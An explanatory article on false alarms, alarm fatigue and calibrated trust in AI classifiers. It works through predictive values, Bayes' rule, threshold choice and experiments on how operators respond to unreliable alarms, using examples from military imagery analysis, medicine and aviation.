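# False alarms, alarm fatigue and calibrated trust in AI classifiers: medicine, aviation, military and intelligence work

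## Alarms, trust and the two ways to get trust wrong

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to a category. An imagery analyst at a military headquarters might use one to search for an opponent's mobile missile launchers. Overnight, satellites and drones have collected 10,020 pictures of the region where the launchers are hidden. Nobody can look at all of them before the morning briefing, so the classifier screens them first and leaves the analyst 216 pictures, each with a red box around a possible launcher. Each box is an alarm, a signal that a target is present. Most of the boxes surround lorries, farm machinery or shadows. For each one, the analyst has to decide whether to report a launcher, look more closely or move on. The analyst also decides, probably without noticing, to believe that the other 9,804 pictures contain no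 launchers.

The analyst can make two kinds of error. After a few hundred lorries, the analyst may start clicking through the queue and miss a real launcher. Or the analyst may report a school bus as a launcher because it had a red box around it. Nurses, pilots and airport screeners can make versions of the same two errors. Most research on these errors comes from human factors, the field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines.

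Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) is a book about the first error, with chapters on the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat, and attempts to win back credibility by explaining why a false alarm happened. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley put both errors into one scheme, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They argued that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers trade off false alarms against missed events without considering how rare the events are. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) drew on research about trust between people to explain why some users rely on a machine too much and others too little.

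### From a score to an alarm

For each picture, a classifier of this kind usually computes a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the picture resembles the launchers in its training data. Somebody picks a threshold, and the program raises an alarm for every picture that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.7, a picture that scores 0.71 joins the queue and one that scores 0.69 does not, though their scores are almost the same. An analyst who sees only red boxes, without the scores, cannot tell a picture that scored 0.71 from one that scored 0.99.

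Each picture then ends up in one of four cells. Suppose that 20 of the 10,020 pictures really show a launcher:

| | Launcher present | No launcher |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit: 16 | False alarm: 200 |
| **No alarm** | Miss: 4 | Correct rejection: 9,800 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the classifier flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of event-free cases that it flags, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Both describe the classifier and are calculated from the columns of the table. The analyst starts with an alarm or its absence, and so needs figures calculated from the rows. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, is 16 of 216, or about 7%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged cases that are event-free, is 9,800 of 9,804, or nearly 100%. The classifier catches 80% of launchers, yet 93% of its alarms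 are false because the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event is present, is only about one in 500.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, assume that operators roughly learn the predictive values from experience, but not the technical rates behind them. This is plausible for alarms, because the analyst opens the boxes and sees what is in them. It is less plausible for silences in imagery work, because nobody opens the unflagged pictures, so nobody finds out about the four missed launchers.

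Names for these quantities differ between fields. Defence engineers, as in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (2017), call sensitivity the probability of detection and the false-positive rate the probability of false alarm. The US National Weather Service reports a false alarm *ratio*, which is false alarms divided by all warnings issued, or 100% minus the PPV. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), put this ratio at 74% for tornado warnings over the preceding five years. The analyst's classifier has a false-positive rate of 2% and a false alarm ratio of 93%. A vendor who advertises the 2% and a user who complains of the 93% are describing the same classifier, so it is useful to check the denominator of any quoted "false alarm rate".

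The analyst's unit also needs its own rule for what counts as a false alarm. The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no funnel touched down inside the warned area while the warning was in force, but Trainor and colleagues found that members of the public define the term in widely varying ways. The unit has to decide, for example, whether an inflatable decoy counts as a launcher, and whether a vehicle that looks exactly like a launcher but carries fuel does.

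Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct rejections into false alarms. Raising it does the reverse. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such problems, therefore treats a detector's ability to tell events from non-events separately from its threshold. (Writers in that tradition often call this ability "sensitivity", which is not the 80% above.) Only a better detector, or better pictures, can reduce both errors together. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, note that the threshold is typically chosen by the system's designer, who will not be the one working through the queue.

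Signal detection theory has long been used in medicine. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, proposed using it in intelligence analysis because analysts, like physicians, often judge quickly from partial and sometimes conflicting information, and no two of their cases are quite alike. He conceded that the analogy is imperfect.

### Why people stop answering

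Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, less often or less carefully after exposure to many that needed no action. Hospital researchers use the term most but have not agreed on a definition. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many described the term loosely without fully defining it. Its own working definition combines a cause (frequent or non-actionable alarms), feelings (sensory overload, emotional strain) and a change in behaviour (desensitisation, reduced response). The behaviour is the most useful part for judging a system because it can be observed in response times and unanswered alarms, whereas the causes vary between wards or headquarters and need different fixes.

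The cry-wolf effect is the part of alarm fatigue that comes from learning that alarms are usually false. It can happen even when alarms are rare. If a smoke detector goes off once a month, always because of toast, the household will learn to ignore it. Michels and colleagues describe staff gradually losing confidence in alarms until they disregard one that signals a real medical problem. People who write about disasters often call the same thing the "false alarm effect", and Major and Atwood, in *Understanding the influence of the “cry wolf hypothesis” and “false alarm effect”*, use "false alarm effect" for both ideas in their title.

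A nuisance alarm, unlike a false alarm, is technically correct but calls for no action. For example, a heart monitor set to sound below 50 beats a minute will sound all night for a distance runner whose heart rate is normally 45 during sleep. The monitor measures correctly, so the nurse learns that its alarms are unimportant rather than wrong. A more accurate sensor would not help, but a lower limit for this patient would stop the noise.

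People can be overloaded even by alarms they trust. If all 216 red boxes held real launchers, the analyst would have no reason to distrust any of them but would still reach the last ones late. Michels and colleagues list an excessive number of true alarms among the triggers of alarm fatigue, alongside false and non-actionable ones. More staff or a queue sorted by urgency would help with overload, but neither would help a household that has stopped trusting its smoke detector.

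The cry-wolf effect can also be accurate learning. An analyst who expects a red box to be wrong 93 times in 100 is right about this classifier. But whether it is sensible to skip the box depends on how much effort a closer look takes and how much harm a missed launcher could do. So it helps to distinguish what people think of a system from what they do with it.

### What people think and what they do

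Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. In their account, information and experience produce beliefs about the machine, and those beliefs produce trust. Trust then shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow.

Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust in a classifier. An analyst may trust it but ignore its alarms because a briefing starts in ten minutes. Another may distrust it but follow it anyway because there is no other way to get through ten thousand pictures. Anyone judging by behaviour alone would get both analysts' trust backwards, so researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and measure behaviour separately.

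In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer divided people's responses to warning systems into compliance and reliance. Compliance is taking the recommended action when the system raises an alarm. Reliance is acting as if all is well when the system is silent. If a cockpit light warns of ice in the carburettor, a pilot complies by turning on the carburettor heat when the light comes on, and relies on the light by leaving the heat off and attending to other things while it is dark. Meyer had already proposed the pair in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), but as possible dimensions of trust rather than as forms of response.

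The distinction matters because compliance should depend on the PPV, the chance that an alarm is true, while reliance should depend on the negative predictive value. A person could sensibly have much of one and little of the other. By this reasoning, false alarms should reduce compliance but not reliance, and misses should do the opposite. Manzey and colleagues describe the research on this prediction as divided, with some studies finding that false alarms reduce both.

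The decision is more complicated when the user can check the alarm. A pilot, who has no quick way to verify an icing alert, can only act on it or not, but an imagery analyst can also enlarge the picture before deciding. Manzey and colleagues treat this as a two-stage decision. The person first judges whether the alarm is so likely to be true or false that checking is not worth the effort, and looks at the underlying data only in the remaining cases. An analyst who checks every alarm and rejects most of them is therefore not suffering from alarm fatigue.

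Recent work on artificial intelligence uses "reliance" more broadly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses it to mean adopting any kind of advice from a system, and "over-reliance" to mean accepting incorrect advice, whether it is an alarm or an all-clear.

### Calibrated trust and its two failures

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which may lead to disuse. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe distrust in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the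 equipment's potential benefit.

Overtrust goes with automation bias, in which people follow wrong machine advice or miss an event because the machine gave no alert. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes a stronger form, in which people defer to the system even when contradictory evidence is available. Distrust goes with algorithm aversion, in which people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. Raees and Papangelis trace automation bias to a belief that the system is superior, and algorithm aversion partly to people's confidence that they can decide without help.

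Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, noted that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them. The same person can do both, so sorting people into believers and sceptics and training each group out of its habit may not be enough. Suppose the analyst gets a better classifier. It raises 100 alarms in open desert, of which 90 are true, and 100 in forest, of which 10 are true. The analyst knows that half of all its alarms are true, and so acts on half of them, picked by a hunch that has nothing to do with terrain. In the desert, the analyst shows algorithm aversion by dismissing 50 alarms, 45 of which were launchers. In the forest, the analyst shows automation bias by accepting 50 alarms, 45 of which were false. The analyst makes both errors despite being right about the classifier's overall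 accuracy.

The analyst's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is low when trust reflects the system as a whole, or its long-run average, rather than the particular function or situation. A colleague who accepted every desert alarm and rejected every forest one would make 20 errors in 200 decisions, compared with the first analyst's 100. Ten of those 20 errors would be launchers missed in the forest, so it would be better still to look closely at the forest alarms. Trust is usefully calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the case at hand.

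A user can likewise trust a classifier's alarms and its silences to different degrees. An analyst who dismisses red boxes all morning but never opens an unflagged picture complies too little with the alarms and perhaps relies too much on the silences.

Raees and Papangelis report a demanding standard for how closely trust must match reliability, on which reliance is appropriate only if the person can tell correct advice from incorrect and acts on the difference. The colleague who accepts all 100 desert alarms fails this standard because ten of them are false. But if the pictures contain no further clue, nobody could have done better, and it seems harsh to call that a failure of trust. A single accepted error is weak evidence of overtrust, but a run of them is much stronger evidence if the system is known to be poor in those conditions or the picture plainly contradicted the alarm.

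### A calibrated classifier is something else

"Calibrated" can also describe the program rather than the person's trust in it. A classifier is calibrated if its scores behave like probabilities, so that 80% of the pictures that score 0.8 contain a launcher. The classifier in the opening example is badly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.7 and calibrated scores, at least 70% of its alarms would have been true, but only 7% were. A common reason for such a gap is that launchers were far more frequent in the training pictures than they are in the field.

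Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. An analyst who has learned that this program's 0.8 means "probably a lorry" has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated classifier. A newcomer who reads a well-calibrated 0.8 as a certainty trusts the classifier too much, and will be wrong one time in five. A well-calibrated classifier can also be useless. A program that gave all 10,020 pictures a score of 0.002 would be almost perfectly calibrated, since about one picture in 500 shows a launcher, but it would not help anyone find the launchers.

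## Working out how many alarms will be true and where to set the threshold

The PPV of 7% in the launcher example came from a table that requires knowing which pictures really showed launchers. A unit deciding whether to use a classifier doesn't have that table, but it usually has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate from the vendor's tests, plus some estimate of how common launchers are. It can calculate the PPV in advance from these three numbers.

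### From three numbers to the PPV

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Write p for the base rate, S for the sensitivity and F for the false-positive rate. True alarms make up a share S × p of all pictures, because a picture has to show a target (p) and the classifier has to flag it (S). False alarms make up a share F × (1 − p). The PPV is the share of true alarms divided by the share of all alarms:

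PPV = (S × p) / (S × p + F × (1 − p))

In a hypothetical example, a unit cuts each day's satellite imagery into 100,000 small square tiles, of which 100 show a target, so the base rate is 0.1%. The unit can run its classifier at a low threshold (setting A) or a higher one (setting B). An analyst needs two minutes to check each alarm.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
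| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| True alarms a day | 95 | 80 |
| Missed targets a day | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms a day | 1,998 | about 200 |
| PPV | 4.5% | 28.6% |
| Analyst-hours a day | about 70 | about 9 |

At setting A, analysts would see 21 false alarms for every true one, and checking all the alarms would take nine people a full shift.

The same calculation is quicker in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Before any alarm, the odds that a tile shows a target are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies these odds by S/F, which is 47.5 at setting A and 400 at setting B, giving odds of about 1 to 21 and 1 to 2.5. Odds also help in checking any vendor's claim, because for at least half the alarms to be true, S/F must be at least as large as the odds against a target. Those odds are 999 to 1 here, so a classifier with 80% sensitivity could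 raise at most one false alarm in about 1,250 target-free tiles.

If 1,000 of the 100,000 tiles showed a target instead of 100, the PPV at setting A would be 32%, with no change to the classifier. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, used this effect in an experiment. Their simulated alarm system for a chemical plant always caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of sound ones. They varied the base rate from 5% to 80% between groups of participants, which produced PPVs from 10% to 90%. A plant manager comparing two of these groups might well conclude that one had the better alarm system, even though both had the same one.

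*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied the calculation to systems that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers already had cheap, reliable radar and accurate detection algorithms for some kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions. But collisions are so rare that the probability of one, given an alarm, can be quite low even when the system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. Experience with other technologies had shown that drivers dislike false warnings, though the calculation predicts only how many alarms will be true, not how drivers will behave. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had already shown that the PPV of automated detectors in general is often low, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

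One way to raise the PPV is to raise the base rate by choosing which cases to run through the classifier. Doctors do this routinely. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that patients who come in with a distinctive rash and a high fever are far more likely than the general public to have the disease, so a positive test is more likely to be correct. The imagery unit could likewise screen only tiles near roads. If this left 10,000 tiles showing 90 of the 100 targets, and the false-positive rate stayed at 2%, the PPV at setting A would rise from 4.5% to 30%.

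The false-positive rate probably would not stay at that level, because lorries cause many of the false alarms and are also found near roads. The 90,000 discarded tiles may be empty hillside that hardly ever sets off the classifier. In the worst case, the filter removes ten targets but none of the 1,998 false alarms, and the PPV falls to 4.1%. The unit would have to measure the false-positive rate again on roadside tiles before counting on any gain.

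Another way to raise the share of true alarms is to warn of a more common event. *False Alarms and Human-Machine Warning Systems* suggests that traffic systems could predict possible conflicts between vehicles instead of collisions, because conflicts are much more probable. Each alarm would then be about something less serious, and a driver who keeps getting warnings of conflicts that resolve themselves may come to regard them as nuisance alarms.

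### What a threshold can change

Settings A and B are almost exactly the same classifier with different thresholds. Signal detection theory measures the classifier's ability to tell target tiles from target-free tiles as d' (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations. The usual calculation assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

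At setting A, 95% of target tiles score above the threshold, so the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations below their average score. Only 2% of target-free tiles score above it, so it is 2.05 standard deviations above their average score. Adding the two distances gives a d' of about 3.7. At setting B, the distances are 0.84 and 2.88, which also add up to about 3.7. Moving the threshold changes the sensitivity and false-positive rate together, along a single curve.

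A d' of 3.7 is high; Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit alert, described below, had a d' of 1.33. Even so, for half its alarms to be true at a base rate of 0.1%, this classifier would need a threshold so high that it missed about 31 of the 100 targets. No threshold on this curve can meet a contract that requires at least 90% sensitivity and at least 50% PPV at that base rate.

### The threshold that costs least

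The best point on the curve depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a tile has a probability q of showing a target, and H(false alarm) and H(miss) are the extra harm each error does compared with the right decision. Raising an alarm has an expected harm of (1 − q) × H(false alarm), and not raising it has an expected harm of q × H(miss). The alarm is worth raising when not raising it has the higher expected harm, which happens when the odds of a target, q/(1 − q), exceed H(false alarm)/H(miss).

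By Bayes' rule, those odds are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a score like this one occurs among target tiles than among target-free tiles. Rearranging gives the standard threshold rule of signal detection theory:

Raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds ((1 − p)/p) × (C(false alarm)/C(miss))

The threshold should be higher when events are rare and lower when misses are much worse than false alarms. If both errors are equally bad, a score in the invented example has to be 999 times more typical of targets than of empty ground before an alarm is worthwhile. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of targets, and the classifier should flag any score even slightly more typical of targets than of empty ground. It would then raise more than 3,000 false alarms a day.

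The rule can also be used in reverse, to find what a chosen threshold implies about the relative harm of missed targets and false alarms. A tile that scores exactly at setting A's threshold has odds of about 1 to 470 of showing a target. Setting A therefore does the least harm overall if one missed target is as bad as about 470 false alarms, which would take analysts nearly 16 hours to check at two minutes each. For setting B the figure is about 23 false alarms, or 45 minutes. Most commanders would say that missing a missile launcher is worse than losing 45 minutes of an analyst's time, so on this reasoning they would choose A or a lower threshold.

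Designers in other fields reason the same way. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, note that designers typically set a low threshold because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, gives the example of airport luggage screening, where the potential harm from a missed weapon justifies a low threshold. She adds that the resulting false alarms may lead screeners to ignore the aid, which could be catastrophic when it flags a real weapon.

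For a classifier whose scores are calibrated probabilities, the rule simplifies to raising an alarm when the score exceeds C(false alarm)/(C(false alarm) + C(miss)). The formula leaves out the base rate because a calibrated score already includes it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied this version to security operations centres, where analysts sort through warnings of attacks on computer networks. They set C(miss) at ten times C(false alarm), which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.0909, far below the 0.5 that many programs use by default.

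In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, the cost-based rule produced far lower losses than fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. This is weak evidence about security centres, because no analysts took part and the losses were measured with the same ten-to-one costs used to choose the threshold, which favoured the cost-based rule. Their design also shows how hard it is to stop thinking of 0.5 as the point of doubt. As a safety measure, they escalate any "highly uncertain" alert even if it falls below the threshold, but they define high uncertainty as a score between 0.45 and 0.55. Every such alert is already well above the threshold of 0.0909, so the safety measure never adds an escalation.

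### Setting the threshold for people and machine together

The rule counts every false alarm as two minutes lost. That may be right for the first of the day, but the two-thousandth also makes analysts less likely to look properly at the next true alarm, and the formula leaves out that effect.

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models the operator as part of the detector. The machine and the person each receive a noisy view of the same situation, and the two views are partly correlated. For example, haze over a valley makes a launcher harder to see for both the classifier and the analyst. The machine raises an alarm when its evidence crosses a threshold, and the person may then examine the data and confirm or reject the alarm. Sorkin and Woods showed that the threshold designers usually chose, which gave the machine alone the best detection and false-alarm rates, does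 not give the best performance for machine and person together. Performance depended heavily on how the person's monitoring strategy interacted with the threshold, and they concluded that designers could achieve large gains by taking the operator's workload into account when setting it.

Ideally, a person using an alarm system requires less evidence of a target after an alarm and more when there is no alarm. People seem to adjust in the right direction, but *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that they adjust too little. The best alarm threshold for an ideal analyst may therefore not be the best for a real one.

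A much cruder calculation is enough to show how the machine's best setting can be the wrong one for the team. If analysts find targets only by answering alarms, then:

Team detection rate = sensitivity × response rate to true alarms

If analysts at setting B answer 95% of the true alarms, the team finds 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of the targets. Setting A flags 95% of the targets, so the team finds more with it only if analysts answer more than 0.76/0.95 = 80% of the true alarms, even though more than 95 alarms in 100 are false. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants, who had no means of checking an alarm, answered a far smaller share when the PPV was low.

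Analysts can fall below 80% without losing any trust in the classifier. A unit with three analysts on eight-hour shifts can check 720 alarms a day, which covers all 280 at setting B but only about a third of those at setting A. If the analysts check setting A's queue in random order, they find about 33 targets instead of 76. Sorting the queue by score would undo this loss, because setting B's alarms are the highest-scoring of setting A's. Multi-level alarms, which distinguish strong from weak evidence, have a similar purpose.

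The product leaves out targets that analysts find without an alarm. Setting B leaves 20 targets a day unflagged and setting A leaves five, so a unit would lose less by choosing B if its analysts also examined raw imagery. But examining unflagged tiles at random would not help much. In the 60 hours a day that setting B saves, analysts could examine about 1,800 of these tiles and would find, on average, about a third of one target. If they spent the same hours on setting A's extra alarms, they would find 15 targets. Analysts are only likely to find many unflagged targets if they have another clue about where to look, such as a radio intercept.

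The product also leaves out the harm from false alarms that people act on. Suppose that analysts wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms they check. That adds two nonexistent launchers to the daily report at setting B and 20 at setting A. How much those 20 matter depends on how the report is used. If a second team reviews it, the team may lose a few hours. But if the report feeds a list of targets for air strikes, the errors may get people killed, and the harm assigned to a false alarm in the threshold rule was far too low.

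Wickens and Colcombe's experiments are evidence against raising thresholds too readily. They asked student pilots to keep a cursor on target with a joystick while an imperfect alert warned them of aircraft that would come within three miles. In one experiment, the simple on-off alert produced ten misses and ten false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the other, it had a lower threshold and produced four misses and 16 false alarms. With the lower threshold, the pilots complied less with the alert, but they identified more accurately which aircraft would come within three miles and did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers have some justification for accepting more false alarms, since systems prone to misses appear to harm performance.

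But 46 of the 80 aircraft were real conflicts. Even the alert with the lower threshold was right 42 times out of 58, a PPV of 72%. If only one aircraft in 100 had been a conflict, its PPV would have been about 2%. The result is a good reason to accept a few extra false alarms where events are common, but it is hard to apply to a classifier at setting A.

### Inputs that are often wrong

The arithmetic is easy, so errors in a forecast of PPV mostly come from its inputs. Perhaps the most common error is to take the base rate from a balanced test set. Researchers often put targets in half of their test cases, because a participant who saw one target in a thousand trials would give them almost nothing to analyse. In Swanson's visual search experiment, for example, half the trials had a target, and the on-off aid had a d' of 2 and was right 84% of the time. At that base rate, 84% of its alarms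 would be true, but if only one trial in a thousand had a target, about 0.5% would be.

The scores of a classifier trained on a balanced set have the same fault. If half of all tiles contain a target, as in the training set, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a tile contains one are 9 to 1. If only 1 tile in 1,000 contains a target, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same score raises them to 9 to 999, or a probability of just under 1%. A unit can correct every score in this way, as long as only the base rate has changed and the targets and the background still look as they did in training.

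The false-positive rate is often uncertain because the test had too few target-free cases. Suppose a vendor tests setting B on 1,000 target-free tiles and gets two false alarms. The estimate is 0.2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. The invented unit's PPV could therefore be anywhere from roughly 77% down to 10%. To narrow this range, the vendor would need tens of thousands of pictures of ordinary countryside, preferably from the region and season in which the unit will work. Adding more pictures of launchers would hardly narrow it.

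Even good estimates go out of date, a problem engineers call drift. If snow makes farm sheds look like launchers and the false-positive rate at setting B triples to 0.6%, the PPV drops from 29% to 12%. Analysts would notice, since their queue would more than double. They might not notice if the opponent moved half the launchers elsewhere. The PPV would fall to 17%, but daily alarms would fall only from 280 to 240, because most of them were already false.

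Daily use could in principle correct these estimates, but many cases never get a reliable label. Some alarms stay unresolved because nobody can tell what is under a tarpaulin. If 60 of a day's 280 alarms turn out to be true, 160 false and 60 undecidable, the PPV lies between 21% (if all the undecided alarms are false) and 43% (if all are true). Leaving the undecided alarms out gives 27%, so two officers could honestly report different PPVs for the same day.

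Sensitivity is even harder to check, because it depends on targets that the classifier did not flag. Finding no launchers in a sample of 1,000 unflagged tiles is statistically compatible with up to about 300 missed launchers among the remaining tiles, three times as many as the unit believed were there in total. The test set offers little protection against this error, because its labelled targets are the ones somebody found, and these probably don't include the best-hidden launchers.

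## How people respond when many alarms are false

The number of targets a team finds depends partly on how many true alarms people answer, which tests of the classifier alone cannot measure. Laboratory experiments give a first estimate. In most, a student does a demanding main task on a computer, such as keeping a drifting cursor centred with a joystick, while alarms go off about something else. The experimenter sets the share of alarms that are true and records how often and how quickly the student answers.

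### How often and how fast people answer

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, interrupted 138 undergraduates with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Central Florida, appears to describe the same 138 students, so the two works count as one experiment. It also reports that the difficulty of the main task and the urgency of the alarm had modest effects on response rates.

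Manzey and colleagues found a different mixture of responses in the first of four experiments, which used the same simulated chemical plant as Wiczorek and Manzey. While 56 students calculated and ordered supplies, an alarm system showed a red light for a faulty container and a green light for a sound one. The students could not check whether the lights were right. Before the test, they practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the system's actual error rates. By the second block of 100 containers, students whose alarms were correct 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were correct 70% or 90% of the time answered almost all of them.

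At the lower PPVs these averages look like probability matching, but most individual students did not match. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. Those who answered some usually answered more than matching would predict, for example 66% when half the alarms were true. In a unit with ten analysts and a mediocre classifier, some analysts will therefore probably answer nearly all the alarms and others almost none, rather than each answering 40%, and whether anyone looks at a real launcher will depend on who is on shift.

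Response times can split in the same way. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, paid participants to track accurately and respond quickly to warnings, and varied the PPV. Responses were fast at high PPVs and mostly slow at low ones. At PPVs in between, they formed a fast cluster and a slow cluster, so the average response time would have described few of them. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were quick at PPVs of 39% and above, and the shift to slow ones came at 25%. Those figures come from one set of bonuses and penalties, so designers should not treat 39% as a general limit.

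### When ignoring alarms is right

Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are true, that nothing distinguishes them from the others, and that ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 75 times. A probability matcher, who answers alarms as often as they are true, answers 25 at random, of which about six are true, and ignores 75, of which about 56 are false, so about 62 decisions are right. Now suppose that answering a false alarm does one unit of harm and ignoring a true one does ten. Ignoring every alarm then causes 250 units of harm, matching causes about 206, and answering every alarm causes 75.

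Matching loses in both cases, and the reason is general. If r is the share of alarms a person answers and q is the PPV, the expected harm per alarm is:

r × (1 − q) × H(false alarm) + (1 − r) × q × H(miss)

Harm changes linearly with r, so it is lowest at r = 0 or r = 1. Answering a random share of the alarms can at best tie with these two policies, when the harms balance exactly. A person who lacks time for all the alarms, or can tell better ones from worse, has good reason to answer only some. But that person should pick the most promising alarms, which a matcher does not do.

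People may use probability matching, choosing each option about as often as it is correct, simply because it feels right. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports experiments with money at stake in which people matched even when the outcomes had no pattern to exploit. Many of the matchers rated the better strategy, always choosing the likelier option, as superior once they had read a description of it. The paper concludes that deliberation can override matching but often does not. Manzey and colleagues suggest that their students also matched because they were reluctant to do nothing when a red light came on and settled for a compromise. If people match for these reasons, a unit could remove much of the matching by working out the better policy and telling its analysts what it is.

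Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, calculate when Aesop's villagers should respond to a cry of wolf. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding costs $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The villagers should therefore come whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 60/600, or 10%, which means tolerating up to nine false alarms in ten. In the story, they gave up when only about two-thirds of the cries had been false.

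Suppose that 40% of the boy's daytime cries are true, but only 5% of his cries at dusk, when he mistakes dogs for wolves. Answering 100 cries at dusk would cost $6,000 and save at most $3,000 worth of sheep, so the villagers should answer only the daytime cries. Someone who knew only that they answered about half of all cries might mistake this for probability matching or alarm fatigue.

When an alarm takes little time to check, checking can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. If an intelligence unit would spend 100 analyst-hours to find one launcher, a two-minute check is worth doing as long as more than one alarm in 3,000 is true. Even setting A in the imagery example, with a PPV of 4.5%, is far above that threshold, so ignoring its alarms makes sense only if there is no time to check them all.

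### When people can check

In the other three experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students could check each light by opening a heat image of the container. The image was always accurate, but students could not order supplies while checking it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Time to check | No check possible | About 8 seconds | About 14 seconds | Check possible |
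| Tasks besides the alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Usual response at a PPV of 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| Usual response at a PPV of 70% | Comply | Check | Check | Comply |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once students could check the alarms. In Experiment 2, nobody ignored 90% of the alarms, even in the group with a PPV of 10%. That group made the right decision on 98% of its alarms. The group with a PPV of 70% did so on 82%, because its members accepted more alarms without checking them.

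Checking the alarms also reduced the amount of other work students did. Students whose alarms were true half the time or less placed about 61 orders per block in Experiment 2, compared with about 75 in Experiment 1. The 14 lost orders were worth 21 points. At a PPV of 10%, checking the alarms earned only about 13 points more than ignoring them all, so it probably wasn't worth the time. At a PPV of 50%, where students without a check could only guess, checking earned several times the points lost by placing fewer orders.

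Manzey and colleagues found that students checked more than the scoring justified, a habit the researchers call "over-checking". The students accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm but not a 10% risk of ignoring a true one, although both errors lost two points. The same habit would be sensible in a chemical plant or an intelligence unit, where a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm.

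In Experiment 3, making the check nearly twice as long reduced checking only slightly. Adding a third task in Experiment 4, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, had a much larger effect. Students now ignored most alarms at a PPV of 10% and accepted most without checking at 70%. When 7% of green lights were wrong, they checked only about 9% of all green lights, compared with about 40% in Experiment 2. These comparisons are less secure than those within each experiment because the students were different, but they suggest that a check does little good if people are too busy to use it.

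### Whether false alarms also weaken reliance

Dixon and Wickens tested the theory that compliance depends only on the PPV and reliance only on the negative predictive value, which would mean that a designer could lower the threshold and lose only compliance. Pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for ground targets and watched four gauges with the help of an alarm. Dixon and colleagues describe the result as only partly consistent with the theory. More misses reduced only reliance, while more false alarms seemed to reduce both, though the evidence was statistically too weak to be conclusive. A follow-up with eye tracking found that false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

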